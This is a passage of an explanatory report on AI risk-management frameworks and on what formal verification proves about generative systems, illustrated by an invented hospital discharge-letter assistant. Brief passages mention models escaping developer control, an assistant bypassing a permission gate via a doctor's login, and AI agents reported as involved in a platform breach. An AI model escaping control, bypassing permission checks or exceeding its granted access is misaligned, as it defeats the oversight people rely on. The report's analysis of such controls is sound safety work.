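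The regulators also exclude deterministic, rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank that copied the hospital's arrangement might use an AI assistant to draft letters to borrowers and a simple program to compare the interest rate in each letter with the rate on file. Neither the assistant nor the program would count as a model under the guidance.

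Even for ordinary models, the guidance is not binding. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for not complying with it, although they may still act if a bank manages model risk so poorly that it leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The regulators' stated reason for the exclusion is novelty. Comparing outputs with outcomes presents a further difficulty. When a model predicts that a borrower will repay, the bank eventually learns whether the prediction was right, because the borrower either repays or defaults. No later event settles whether a letter was a fair account of a loan or a hospital stay. Someone has to read it and decide, which makes each check expensive and open to dispute.

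In the April bulletin, the OCC said the three agencies would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that the request was still only planned, and it does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate FDIC request for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology.

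Supervisors have already begun asking banks in routine examinations how they use AI in lending and what controls they have, according to CNA. By October, they were asking whether people remain involved in key decisions and how a bank would shut down an autonomous system, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

The OCC then partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 by issuing Bulletin 2026-54, a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic systems. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four tiers of risk, from internal tools under full human control to systems that act with significant autonomy and could affect customers or their money. The tier depends mainly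 on what the system can do and how bad a failure would be. A simple program that can start payments may therefore rank as riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

Two of the OCC's points apply to a hospital that signs 10,000 letters a month. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that a single round of validation may not be enough for a system whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes when the supplier updates it. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that reviewers need the time, information and authority to reject an output, and that a high volume of approvals can undermine their oversight. If the hospital's doctors have thirty seconds for each draft, the assistant in practice has more autonomy than it was formally given.

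The OCC has created no new requirements and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Banks can prepare for the examiners' questions, but answering them does not lead to certification.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish their own frameworks, called frontier safety frameworks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with one, more than double the number at the start of that year. These frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. The developer tests each new model for dangerous abilities. If the model reaches a stated threshold, the developer applies stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or restricted access, or delays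 the release.

Most of the commitments are voluntary, but legislators have begun to attach consequences to them. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework.

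In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took the criteria from a proposal that adapts risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for use in AI. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework did not mention it, to 100%, if it met the highest possible standard. They scored commitments worded "we may consider" lower than those worded "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed all of it. The overall score is the equally weighted average of the scores on four dimensions.

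| Dimension | Highest score | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision any of the 12 had for each criterion. It is 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. But the ceiling is only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that covers tolerances and the evidence that a safeguard is strong enough, so the developers have no good example to copy there.

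Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Outsiders could see when the invented hospital exceeded its tolerance of 0.5 serious harms a month or quietly raised it, even if they objected to the figure. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

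The scores measure what companies have written down, against a benchmark that no AI developer was likely to meet. A careful developer would score badly if its document were short, and a developer could ignore the detailed document that earned it a good score. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a published description of a model and its test results), although it had committed to sharing such results. Stelling and colleagues also did not judge the quality of a company's processes, so a company could earn credit for stating a threshold that was far too high. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score applies to a version of its framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

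Rankings also depend on what the scorers read. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The low scores therefore show that outsiders can't use the documents to predict what a company will do, but they show much less about how safe its models are.

The frontier frameworks are nearly irrelevant to the hospital, because a developer could keep every commitment about biological weapons and still supply a model that writes 50 mg instead of 5 mg.

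### What conformity shows

None of the frameworks compared in the table requires formal verification, although an organisation could choose it as one of its safeguards.

| Framework | Legal status | Object assessed | Place of human review | Place of formal verification | What conformity shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF and Generative AI Profile | Voluntary | How an organisation manages its AI systems | Staff define and document oversight | Optional | The organisation achieved the outcomes it selected |
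| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; auditors can certify | An organisation's AI management system | The organisation decides | Optional | The management processes exist |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | An organisation's risk process | The organisation decides | Optional | The organisation used recognised techniques |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Law for providers of high-risk systems, once the duties apply | The provider's risk management for one system | A separate duty in the same Act | Optional; testing is compulsory | The provider looked for foreseeable risks, reduced them and tested the system |
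| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Guidance that regulators do not enforce | Quantitative models; generative AI excluded | Experts challenge the model, not each output | Optional | Nothing about a generative system |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Aid for examiners; no new requirements | A bank's use of generative and agentic AI | Substantive oversight, especially where a failure would be serious | Optional | Banks have nothing to conform to |
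| Frontier safety frameworks | Mostly voluntary; fines possible in California | A model's potential for catastrophe | People decide whether to release a model | Optional | The developer kept its own commitments |

In every row, the organisation arranges human review and an auditor examines the arrangement. The auditor can confirm that the hospital requires a doctor to sign each letter, that it trains its doctors and that the signatures are there. The auditor cannot learn from these checks whether the doctors catch 60% of faulty drafts or 20%.

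Suppose two hospitals have the same assistant, doctors and paperwork. Both estimate a 0.2% chance that a faulty letter causes serious harm, calculate an expected 0.4 serious harms a month, and accept the risk because it is below the tolerance of 0.5. The true chance is 0.1% at the first hospital but 1% at the second, perhaps because its patients are frailer and fewer have a regular family doctor. The second hospital harms ten times as many people, yet an auditor who checks conformity will find identical records at both. Good monitoring would eventually reveal the difference, but only if staff trace harms back to letters.

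Organisations rarely do that kind of tracing. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that reported how they manage AI risk. Few of the 20 systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the world. Other studies in the same review found that even leading developers often had no system for connecting real incidents with their safety documents. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap between the median and the peer ceiling could make AI development substantially safer if better frameworks go with lower risk. That assumption is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it properly.

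A certificate also doesn't rule out a serious failure. According to Khaleej Times, OpenAI, which holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, developed the AI agents involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The breach doesn't make the certificate false, because the auditors never claimed that OpenAI's agents would stay within their limits.

### What a framework does that the other methods cannot

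The hospital has to decide how much harm to tolerate, whether to tell patients that an AI system drafted their letters, and when to switch the assistant off. Neither a proof nor a careful review of the letters can settle these questions. Without a framework, the hospital often makes these decisions by default, and afterwards nobody can say who made them. The outcomes in NIST's framework include a written record of who is responsible for each part of the work and mechanisms for shutting down a system that does not perform as intended.

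Some evidence suggests that responsibility changes behaviour. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. They propose to use this effect by having independent auditors question developers about their own work, without AI assistance, and halt the work if nobody on the team can explain it. A hospital could do something similar by asking a doctor, an hour after signing a letter, what it said about the patient's medication.

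A framework also covers harms that nobody can write as a specification. No program can check that letters are kind, or that young doctors are still learning to summarise a case. NIST recommends finding ways to track such risks without a metric, giving users and affected people channels to report problems, and having a procedure for responding to unforeseen risks. If twenty patients complain that their letters alarmed them, the hospital can change the instructions it gives the assistant without first defining "alarming".

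The arithmetic of the cycle is useful even when its inputs are guesses. From it, the hospital's managers learn that they need to find out whether the chance of serious harm from a faulty letter is above or below 0.25%. They can also plan for the highest value they find plausible. If that is 1%, a tolerance of 0.5 serious harms a month allows 50 faulty letters among the 10,000 that go out, an error rate of 0.5%. If senior doctors check about 600 released letters against the full notes and find no fault, the hospital has 95% confidence that it meets this target. On the invented figures, the hospital would almost certainly fail this check, since 200 faulty letters a month is a rate of 2%.

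## What formal verification proves, and which parts of a generative system it reaches

A sample of letters gives the hospital an error rate, whereas a proof can rule out one precisely defined kind of error in every letter. Formal verification works much better on a generative system's outputs and the ordinary software around its neural network than on the network itself.

### How a proof covers every input

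A verifier needs a precondition, a program and a postcondition. The precondition states what must be true of the input, and the postcondition states how the result must relate to the input. The verifier must show that whenever the program runs on an input that satisfies the precondition, the postcondition holds afterwards.

Suppose the hospital wants a function that caps a dose. It takes a proposed dose d, the patient's weight w and the highest permitted dose per kilogram, m.

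```
cap(d, w, m):
    most = m × w
    if d > most, return most
    otherwise, return d
```

The precondition is that d, w and m are whole numbers and none is negative. The postcondition has two parts, with r for the result:

r ≤ m × w

if d ≤ m × w, then r = d

The second part is there because a function that always returned zero would satisfy the first.

The program has only two paths, and the proof covers both. If d is greater than m × w, the function returns m × w. The result then equals the limit, so the first part of the postcondition holds and the second part doesn't apply. If d is at most m × w, the function returns d, so both parts hold. The postcondition is therefore true for every dose, weight and limit that the precondition allows, which a tester could not establish by trying even a million combinations.

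Programmers usually leave such reasoning to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The verifier gives the solver the precondition and the opposite of the postcondition. On the path where the function returns m × w, breaking the first part of the postcondition would require m × w to be greater than itself, which is impossible. The solver rules out the other violations in the same way. Since no counterexample exists, the postcondition always holds. If the solver does find values, the programmer gets a concrete input that breaks the program. If the solver runs out of time, the postcondition is neither proved nor disproved.

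This proof assumes that whole numbers can be as large as necessary, but computers often store them in a fixed amount of space. Suppose the programmer keeps weights in grams and the limit in micrograms per kilogram, and uses numbers that can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The function multiplies the weight by the limit, then divides the product by 1,000. With a limit of 15,000 micrograms per kilogram, the product for an 80 kg patient is 1.2 billion, which gives the correct cap of 1,200 mg. For a 150 kg patient the product is 2.25 billion, which doesn't fit. In some programming languages it wraps round to a negative number, and the function returns a negative dose.

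A verifier that models the computer's arithmetic would reject this version. The programmer could use a larger number type, or add a precondition that the patient weighs at most 140 kg. The proof would then succeed, but with the precondition, someone would have to make sure that the program never calls the function for a heavier patient.

A program may repeat a loop any number of times, so nobody can list all the paths through it. The usual solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a program that reverses the digits of a number by moving one digit at a time from the end of the original number to the end of the result. Starting from 123 and 0, it reaches 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. The invariant is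 that finishing the reversal from the current pair would give the right answer. This is true at the start and each pass preserves it, so when no digits remain, the result must be the right answer, however long the original number was.

A programmer can use a proof assistant such as Lean or Coq instead of a solver. A person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. For the digit-reversing program, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 found the invariant and wrote a proof of about 150 lines in roughly two minutes. Nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, because the kernel would reject an invalid step whoever wrote it.

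Solvers are faster, but a programmer has little recourse when one times out, as *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) points out. Serbanuta and colleagues add that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from its file, whereas a solver-based tool such as Verus gives only its verdict. They sell a tool that uses Lean, but their point is fair.

### What a proof leaves to trust

The trusted computing base is everything that has to be correct for a proof to guarantee what it appears to guarantee. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) say it includes the specification, verifier, compiler, libraries, operating system and hardware. For the dose function, the hospital also has to trust the software that supplies the patient's weight.

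The compiler translates the programmer's code into instructions for the chip, and a compiler bug can make a correct program misbehave. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers for the programming language C in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, wrote random programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed for a valid program, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another.

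One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler that its developers had largely proved correct. In an early version, Csmith found six bugs in the unverified part that first processes the C code. One made the compiler treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC chip. The description set no upper limit on a number that had to fit in 16 bits, so CompCert could generate an instruction containing a number too large for it. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the error.

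Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle section, which rearranges programs to make them faster. They had designed Csmith, their generator of test programs, mainly to test this part of a compiler. In GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers, the middle sections accounted for at least 124 of the 281 bugs they reported. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong translations. Csmith didn't generate programs with text strings, decimal fractions or several other common features, so the result doesn't cover those.

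In their 2017 study, Fonseca and colleagues examined distributed systems, in which several servers must agree on shared data even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar).

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when it got half |
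| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A test compared the wrong item, so it could never fail |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The build tool stopped reading the verifier's report at a line stating that there were no errors, so it missed a later line stating that the prover had crashed. The prover did crash, because IronFleet's download combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. The tool then approved any program, even one that contained a deliberate falsehood. The core of the verifier, which does the logical reasoning, had no known fault.

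Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four mature, unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the mature systems do far more and have far more users. But they looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. They attribute this to redundancy, since a verified part fails only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or verifier has a matching flaw that hides it.

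Both studies are old, and neither gives a failure rate for verified software in general. They do suggest looking for faults in the connecting code, which in the distributed systems was typically only a few hundred lines long. In the hospital, the equivalent is the code that finds the dose in a letter and fetches the patient's record. A proof that the comparison works is of little use if that code fetches the record of another patient with the same name.

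### The neural network itself

Most attempts to verify a neural network concern local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the network's answer. Take a network f that sorts X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture", and an X-ray x₀. The network is locally robust at x₀ if, for every image x,

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x₀)

The left side means that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, for instance 1% of full brightness. The claim covers every such image, including any that an attacker has altered. It doesn't mean that the answer is right, because a network that misses a fracture in the original may also miss it in every nearby image.

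Verifying a neural network can take a lot of computation because of the network's structure. A common type of artificial neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula that a solver can handle easily. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers can rule out most patterns without examining them, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

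Approximation takes less computation but can give a loose bound. For example, a network might take an input x between −1 and 1 and add the outputs of two neurons. One neuron outputs x if x is positive, the other outputs −x if x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so an approximation that treats the neurons separately bounds the sum at 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two outputs are never both positive. To prove that the sum stays below 1.5, the verifier has to split the problem into positive and negative inputs. This is easy with two neurons, but each further split can double the number of cases.

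In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues call methods that settle every case exactly "complete" and those that use approximation "incomplete". Incomplete methods handle larger networks and never miss a violation, but they can raise false alarms, as the limit of 2 does in this example. Even simple analyses can take from seconds to days.

Developers of these tools compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular sets of problems and nine extended ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next competition, in Lisbon, which again measured how fast the tools were and how well they scaled to larger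 networks. Dolcetti and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the competition's networks have from a few hundred to a few million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Large language models can have hundreds of billions, roughly a hundred thousand times as many as the largest of these networks. Few verification publications deal with transformers, the design behind most language models. This fits NIST's view that formal verification of large models is not generally achievable.

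Even with more computing power, it would be hard to specify what to prove. For an X-ray, "every pixel within 1%" is a sensible definition of a small change. In a patient's notes, the size of an edit doesn't determine whether it matters, since deleting "no" from "no known allergies" should alter the letter but paraphrasing every sentence shouldn't affect the letter's meaning. A proof of robustness for a language model would have to separate edits that should change the letter's meaning from those that shouldn't, and that requires a precise definition of meaning.

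### A single output

The hospital can avoid the network altogether by checking what it produces. A sound check works equally well whoever or whatever wrote the output.

Structured data is the simplest case. Suppose the assistant returns its medication list as a table with columns for drug, dose and unit. A program can confirm that each drug is on the hospital's list, that each dose matches the record and that the follow-up date falls after the discharge date. Each check is a calculation on one table and needs no theorem. A theorem would be useful for showing that the checking program gives the right result on every table.

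A mathematical proof is also easy to check if its author writes it in a language such as Lean. The reader must still confirm that the formal theorem is the one people care about, but doesn't have to follow the proof.

Computer code is harder to verify because a proof must cover every possible input, and the AI system has to supply that proof along with the code. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested models on this with 1,006 programming-contest problems whose specifications experts had reviewed. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from a description for 97.51% of the problems. Given the specification and the code, it produced an acceptable proof for 13.82%. When it had to write all three itself, it succeeded on 6.76%. Each figure is for a single attempt.

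Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues reported proofs for every problem in a slightly different version of the benchmark, which has 1,007 problems and 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proofs in about 35 hours for $1,792, and the median proof took 3.4 minutes. As in the 13.82% test, the model received the specification and the code. However, it worked in Lean rather than Verus, and it could submit each proof up to 40 times and read the error messages between attempts.

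For a closer comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues ran the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. Opus 5.5 solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. So much of the improvement comes from letting the model try again, although Opus 5.5 is also newer than GPT-5.5 and may have seen the published Verus proofs in training.

Repeated attempts don't weaken the result, as they would in a statistical test, because a sound kernel rejects every invalid proof. But if the checker has a flaw, more attempts give the model more chances to hit it.

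Older, smaller or less well-equipped systems do much worse. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested three models with VeriFast, a verifier for C programs. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six openly available models one attempt at each of 100 theorems. Three models proved none, and the best proved 12. All the theorems that any model proved had short or medium-length known proofs.

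| Task | AI system | Success |
|---|---|---|
| VeriContest: write specification, code and proof | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 6.76% |
| VeriContest: write the proof only | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 13.82% |
| VeriContest's 50 longest proofs: write the proof only | Claude Opus 5.5, up to ten attempts | 98% |
| VeriContest restated in Lean: write the proof only | Claude Opus 5.5, up to 40 submissions | 100% |
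| C functions checked with VeriFast | Three models | 31.4% |
| 100 Coq theorems: write the proof only | Six open models, one attempt | 0% to 12% |

The 100% figure still depends on steps that nobody proved. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate every specification for their own tool. A translation program did this for 768 problems, and AI agents did it for the other 239. Test cases confirmed 658 of the restated specifications, and an AI agent reviewed another 211. The remaining 138 belong to groups from which the agent reviewed only a sample. The reviews found no errors. Nobody had proved the translation of the programs into Lean either, although the translated programs gave the same output as the originals on all 19,555 test cases that ran.

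Contest problems are also small and self-contained. Ma and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to repair 500 real faults in existing Python software, where a repair might change 14 lines in a project with thousands. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every hidden test failed on some input that verification revealed. One of the 500 faults made a plotting library cut off part of a histogram, and a correct repair had to draw a frame that exactly enclosed every point. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85.0% to 95.1%.

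The verifiers in that experiment couldn't check the projects' Python code directly, so Ma and colleagues proved facts about a translation of each repair into a language the verifier accepts. They also made assumptions about the unchanged functions that each repair calls, and tested those assumptions on large numbers of generated inputs. The proof covers every input to the translation, but the only evidence that the translation matches the Python comes from tests and AI reviewers.

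Anyone reporting that a program "verified" has to state what the verifier checked. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which the verifier accepted 99.1% of the generated programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no postcondition.

### The software around the model

A hospital's AI assistant combines a language model with ordinary programs that control which records the assistant may open, what form its answers must take and what happens to its drafts. Programmers can verify these programs with the same methods that work for other software, and the proofs can hold regardless of what the model writes.

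The dose cap shows how. Its proof covers every proposed dose, so it doesn't matter whether the dose comes from a doctor, a good model or a broken one. A permission rule works in the same way. Suppose the assistant may read the records of patients on its own ward and save drafts, but may not issue prescriptions. Before the hospital's software carries out any action the model requests, a small program compares the request with the rule. The property to prove is

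carried out(a) ⇒ permitted(a)

for every action a that the model could request. The proof treats the model's output as arbitrary input, so replacing the model doesn't invalidate it.

The proof covers only actions that go through that program. If the assistant can also run commands under a doctor's login, it can bypass the program and issue a prescription, even though the proof is still valid. The hospital must also trust the data the rule uses, such as the list of which patients are on which ward.

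Limits on the number of actions raise another problem. Suppose the assistant may send at most ten messages a day. The gate adds one to a counter after each message and blocks further messages when the counter reaches ten. For a single copy of the program, it is easy to prove the invariant that the number of messages never exceeds ten. If two copies run at once, both can read a count of nine and send a message, bringing the total to eleven. A proof has to account for this, and verifying programs that do several things at once is considerably harder. None of the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined used several threads within one server.

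Software can also control the form of an answer as the model writes it. At each step, the decoder can exclude any token that would break the required format, so that the dose field contains only a number. If the decoder's program is correct and the answer isn't cut short, the answer will have the right form. But 5 and 50 both fit the format, so it doesn't protect against a tenfold overdose. The hospital would still need to compare the number with the record.

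### Checking text with logic

Some tools try to check ordinary sentences with a solver. Amazon Web Services sells one called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a policy document, and a language model turns it into variables and logical rules for the customer to review. When an AI assistant later gives an answer, a language model translates it into values for those variables. A solver then checks whether the values follow from the rules, contradict them, or could be right or wrong depending on facts the answer leaves out.

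Suppose the invented hospital has a policy that patients over 65 who take warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, must have a blood test within seven days of discharge. The translated rule would be

age > 65 and takes warfarin ⇒ days until test ≤ 7

A draft letter tells a 70-year-old patient on warfarin to have a blood test in two weeks. The translator records an age of 70, "yes" for warfarin and 14 days until the test. The solver finds that these values contradict the rule, so the hospital can stop the letter. If the letter doesn't give the patient's age, the solver can't determine whether the advice breaks the rule, because the same advice would be acceptable for a patient of 60.

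Only the solver's step is a proof, and it establishes that the translated values contradict the translated rule. The language model can mistranslate either the policy or the letter. If it turns "over 65" into "65 or over", the check will be wrong for patients aged exactly 65. If the letter says the patient stopped taking warfarin in March and the model records "yes" for warfarin, the solver will correctly derive a contradiction from a false value.

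A person can correct the rules once, before anyone uses them. The translation of letters is more worrying, because each letter needs a new translation that nobody checks in advance. Amazon's system makes several translations and compares them, which helps when the mistakes vary. But language models often make the same mistake, so an ambiguous sentence can produce the same error in every translation.

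Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for the product. "Up to" makes this a best result rather than a minimum, and the claim is statistical even though the tool uses a solver. If the tool gave the right verdict on 99% of correct letters and 99% of faulty ones, then among the hospital's 10,000 drafts it would miss about 3 of the 300 with faulty narratives and wrongly stop about 97 of the other 9,700. The hospital would have to measure the tool's accuracy on its own policies and letters before relying on a rate close to 99%.

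Research on software specifications suggests how hard the translation can be. GPT-5.5 turned descriptions into acceptable specifications for 57.16% of the VeriContest problems. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 and earlier on 164 short problems, and the best succeeded on 28.05%. That score is probably too low, because a correct specification could fail if the model couldn't complete the proofs used to test it. These figures don't predict how Amazon's product will perform, partly because a sentence about warfarin is simpler than a description of a program, but they are a reason to test the translation separately from the solver.

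A letter can pass this check and still be false, because the solver compares it only with the policy. If the patient has never taken warfarin, a letter that says she takes it and recommends a test in five days can still follow the rule. To catch the error, the hospital would also need to compare the letter with her record.

### Properties with no usable specification

Dolcetti and colleagues observe that the properties of generated content are harder to identify and define than those of a system that sorts inputs into categories. For a discharge summary, completeness and fairness are probably the hardest properties to define.

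The hospital could define a complete letter as one that mentions every diagnosis in the patient's record. A program can check that, but the letter for a patient with forty entries would list a sprained ankle from 1998 alongside a new cancer. Limiting the rule to diagnoses from this stay would remove the ankle, but in another patient's letter it would leave out the old kidney disease that makes a new drug dangerous. The hospital could add kidney disease to the rule, but other exceptions would remain, because what a summary may omit depends on the patient, the treatment and what the family doctor already knows.

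Fairness is even harder to define. A letter might say that the patient refused a scan. The record confirms this, but also shows that a nurse offered the scan at three in the morning, when the patient was confused, and that nobody asked again. Every sentence in the letter is accurate, but a reader would still get the wrong idea of the patient. A verifier could detect the omission if somebody had written a rule about offers made at night, but nobody would think to write one before seeing the case.

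Even afterwards, two careful doctors may disagree over whether the letter misleads, which leaves the verifier with no settled statement to prove.

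## When the specification is not what was wanted

A proof can show that a program never exceeds a dose limit even though a patient receives almost twice that limit, because the proof is about the specification, which may not match the requirement. Specification fidelity is how well a specification captures the requirement. It differs from verifier soundness, since a verifier can be sound even when the specification is bad. IronFleet's checking was unsound when its build tool approved programs after its prover had crashed, but repairing the tool would not have fixed a specification that allowed the wrong behaviour.

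Once engineers have good evidence that a verifier is sound, they can rely on it for every program they check. But for each new specification, they have to judge again whether it matches what people wanted. They can't settle this by proof alone, because people usually state what they want in ordinary language, if they state it at all.

### A weight in the wrong units

Suppose a drug has a maximum dose of 15 mg per kilogram, and a doctor proposes 2,000 mg for a patient who weighs 70 kg. The hospital's program for capping doses should reduce this to 1,050 mg. But a nurse uses a scale set to pounds, reads 154, and types that number into a field meant for kilograms. The program multiplies 15 by 154, gets a cap of 2,310 mg, and returns the full 2,000 mg. The patient receives about 29 mg per kilogram.

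The proof is still correct. It shows that the result r is at most m × w, where m is the limit per kilogram and w is the weight, and 2,000 is less than 15 × 154.

In *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explain what is missing. A requirement concerns the environment, which here includes the patient, the nurse and the scale. A specification describes what the program must do. To get from one to the other, people need domain knowledge, meaning facts about the environment that hold whatever the program does. In symbols,

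K, S ⊢ R

which means that the requirement R follows from the domain knowledge K and the specification S together. For the invented drug:

- S: r ≤ m × w
- K: w is the patient's weight in kilograms, m is 15, and the nurse gives exactly r milligrams
- R: the patient receives at most 15 mg per kilogram of body weight

If everything in K is true, R follows by substitution. In this case w was not the weight in kilograms, so R did not follow, and the patient received too much.

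According to *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo page for students, Zave and Jackson use "designation" to mean the informal description of what a formal term refers to. The designation of w is "the patient's weight in kilograms". The verifier does not use this description, so it would accept the same proof if w were the patient's age.

A precondition that rejects weights above 300 kg wouldn't catch the mistake, since some patients do weigh 154 kg. Comparing the new weight with the patient's last recorded one probably would, if there is an earlier weight and somebody entered it in kilograms. The hospital would then depend on a different but safer fact about the world.

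A specification can also be wrong when all the data are right. Suppose the pharmacist meant a limit of 15 mg per kilogram per day, but the programmer wrote a specification that applies that limit to each dose. A 70 kg patient who receives 1,050 mg three times a day gets three times the intended limit. The hospital can fix the first mistake by changing how staff record weights, but it can fix this one only by rewriting the specification.

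### Three questions about a "verified" program

Researchers often report the share of AI-written programs that a verifier accepted. Vempaty and colleagues argue that this measure conflates three questions: whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures the requirement.

They illustrate the difference with a program that should return the largest number in a list. In one version, a specification file contains a good definition of "largest", but the program has no postcondition. The definition therefore plays no part in the proof, and the verifier can accept a program that returns the wrong number. In another version, the postcondition refers to a definition called MaxCorrect, which only requires the result to be zero or more. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0 and still satisfies its specification.

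A faithful postcondition for a non-empty list has two parts:

r is in the list

x ≤ r for every x in the list

Without the first part, 1,000 would be an acceptable answer for 5, 3, 7. Without the second, 3 would be.

To see how often proofs fail to refer to a specification, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced Li and colleagues' 2025 method. A model writes a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and a compiler translates the program into Python. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each of the 164 short exercises in HumanEval, a standard coding test, and checked whether each accepted program had at least one postcondition that named a definition from its specification. They repeated this on two harder collections.

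| Collection | Verifier accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition names a specification definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

The prompt probably explains much of this. It contains an example, copied from Li and colleagues, in which the program has no postcondition. The example lists expected results for some inputs, but Dafny assumes these during verification and checks them only when the program runs. For most of the programs, then, the verifier had proved little more than basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops. Vempaty and colleagues blame how researchers report the results, not the method.

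On the first attempt, 92.6% of the programs also passed HumanEval's ordinary tests, and 77.4% passed a stricter set. The tests were good evidence that these programs worked, and the proofs added almost no further evidence.

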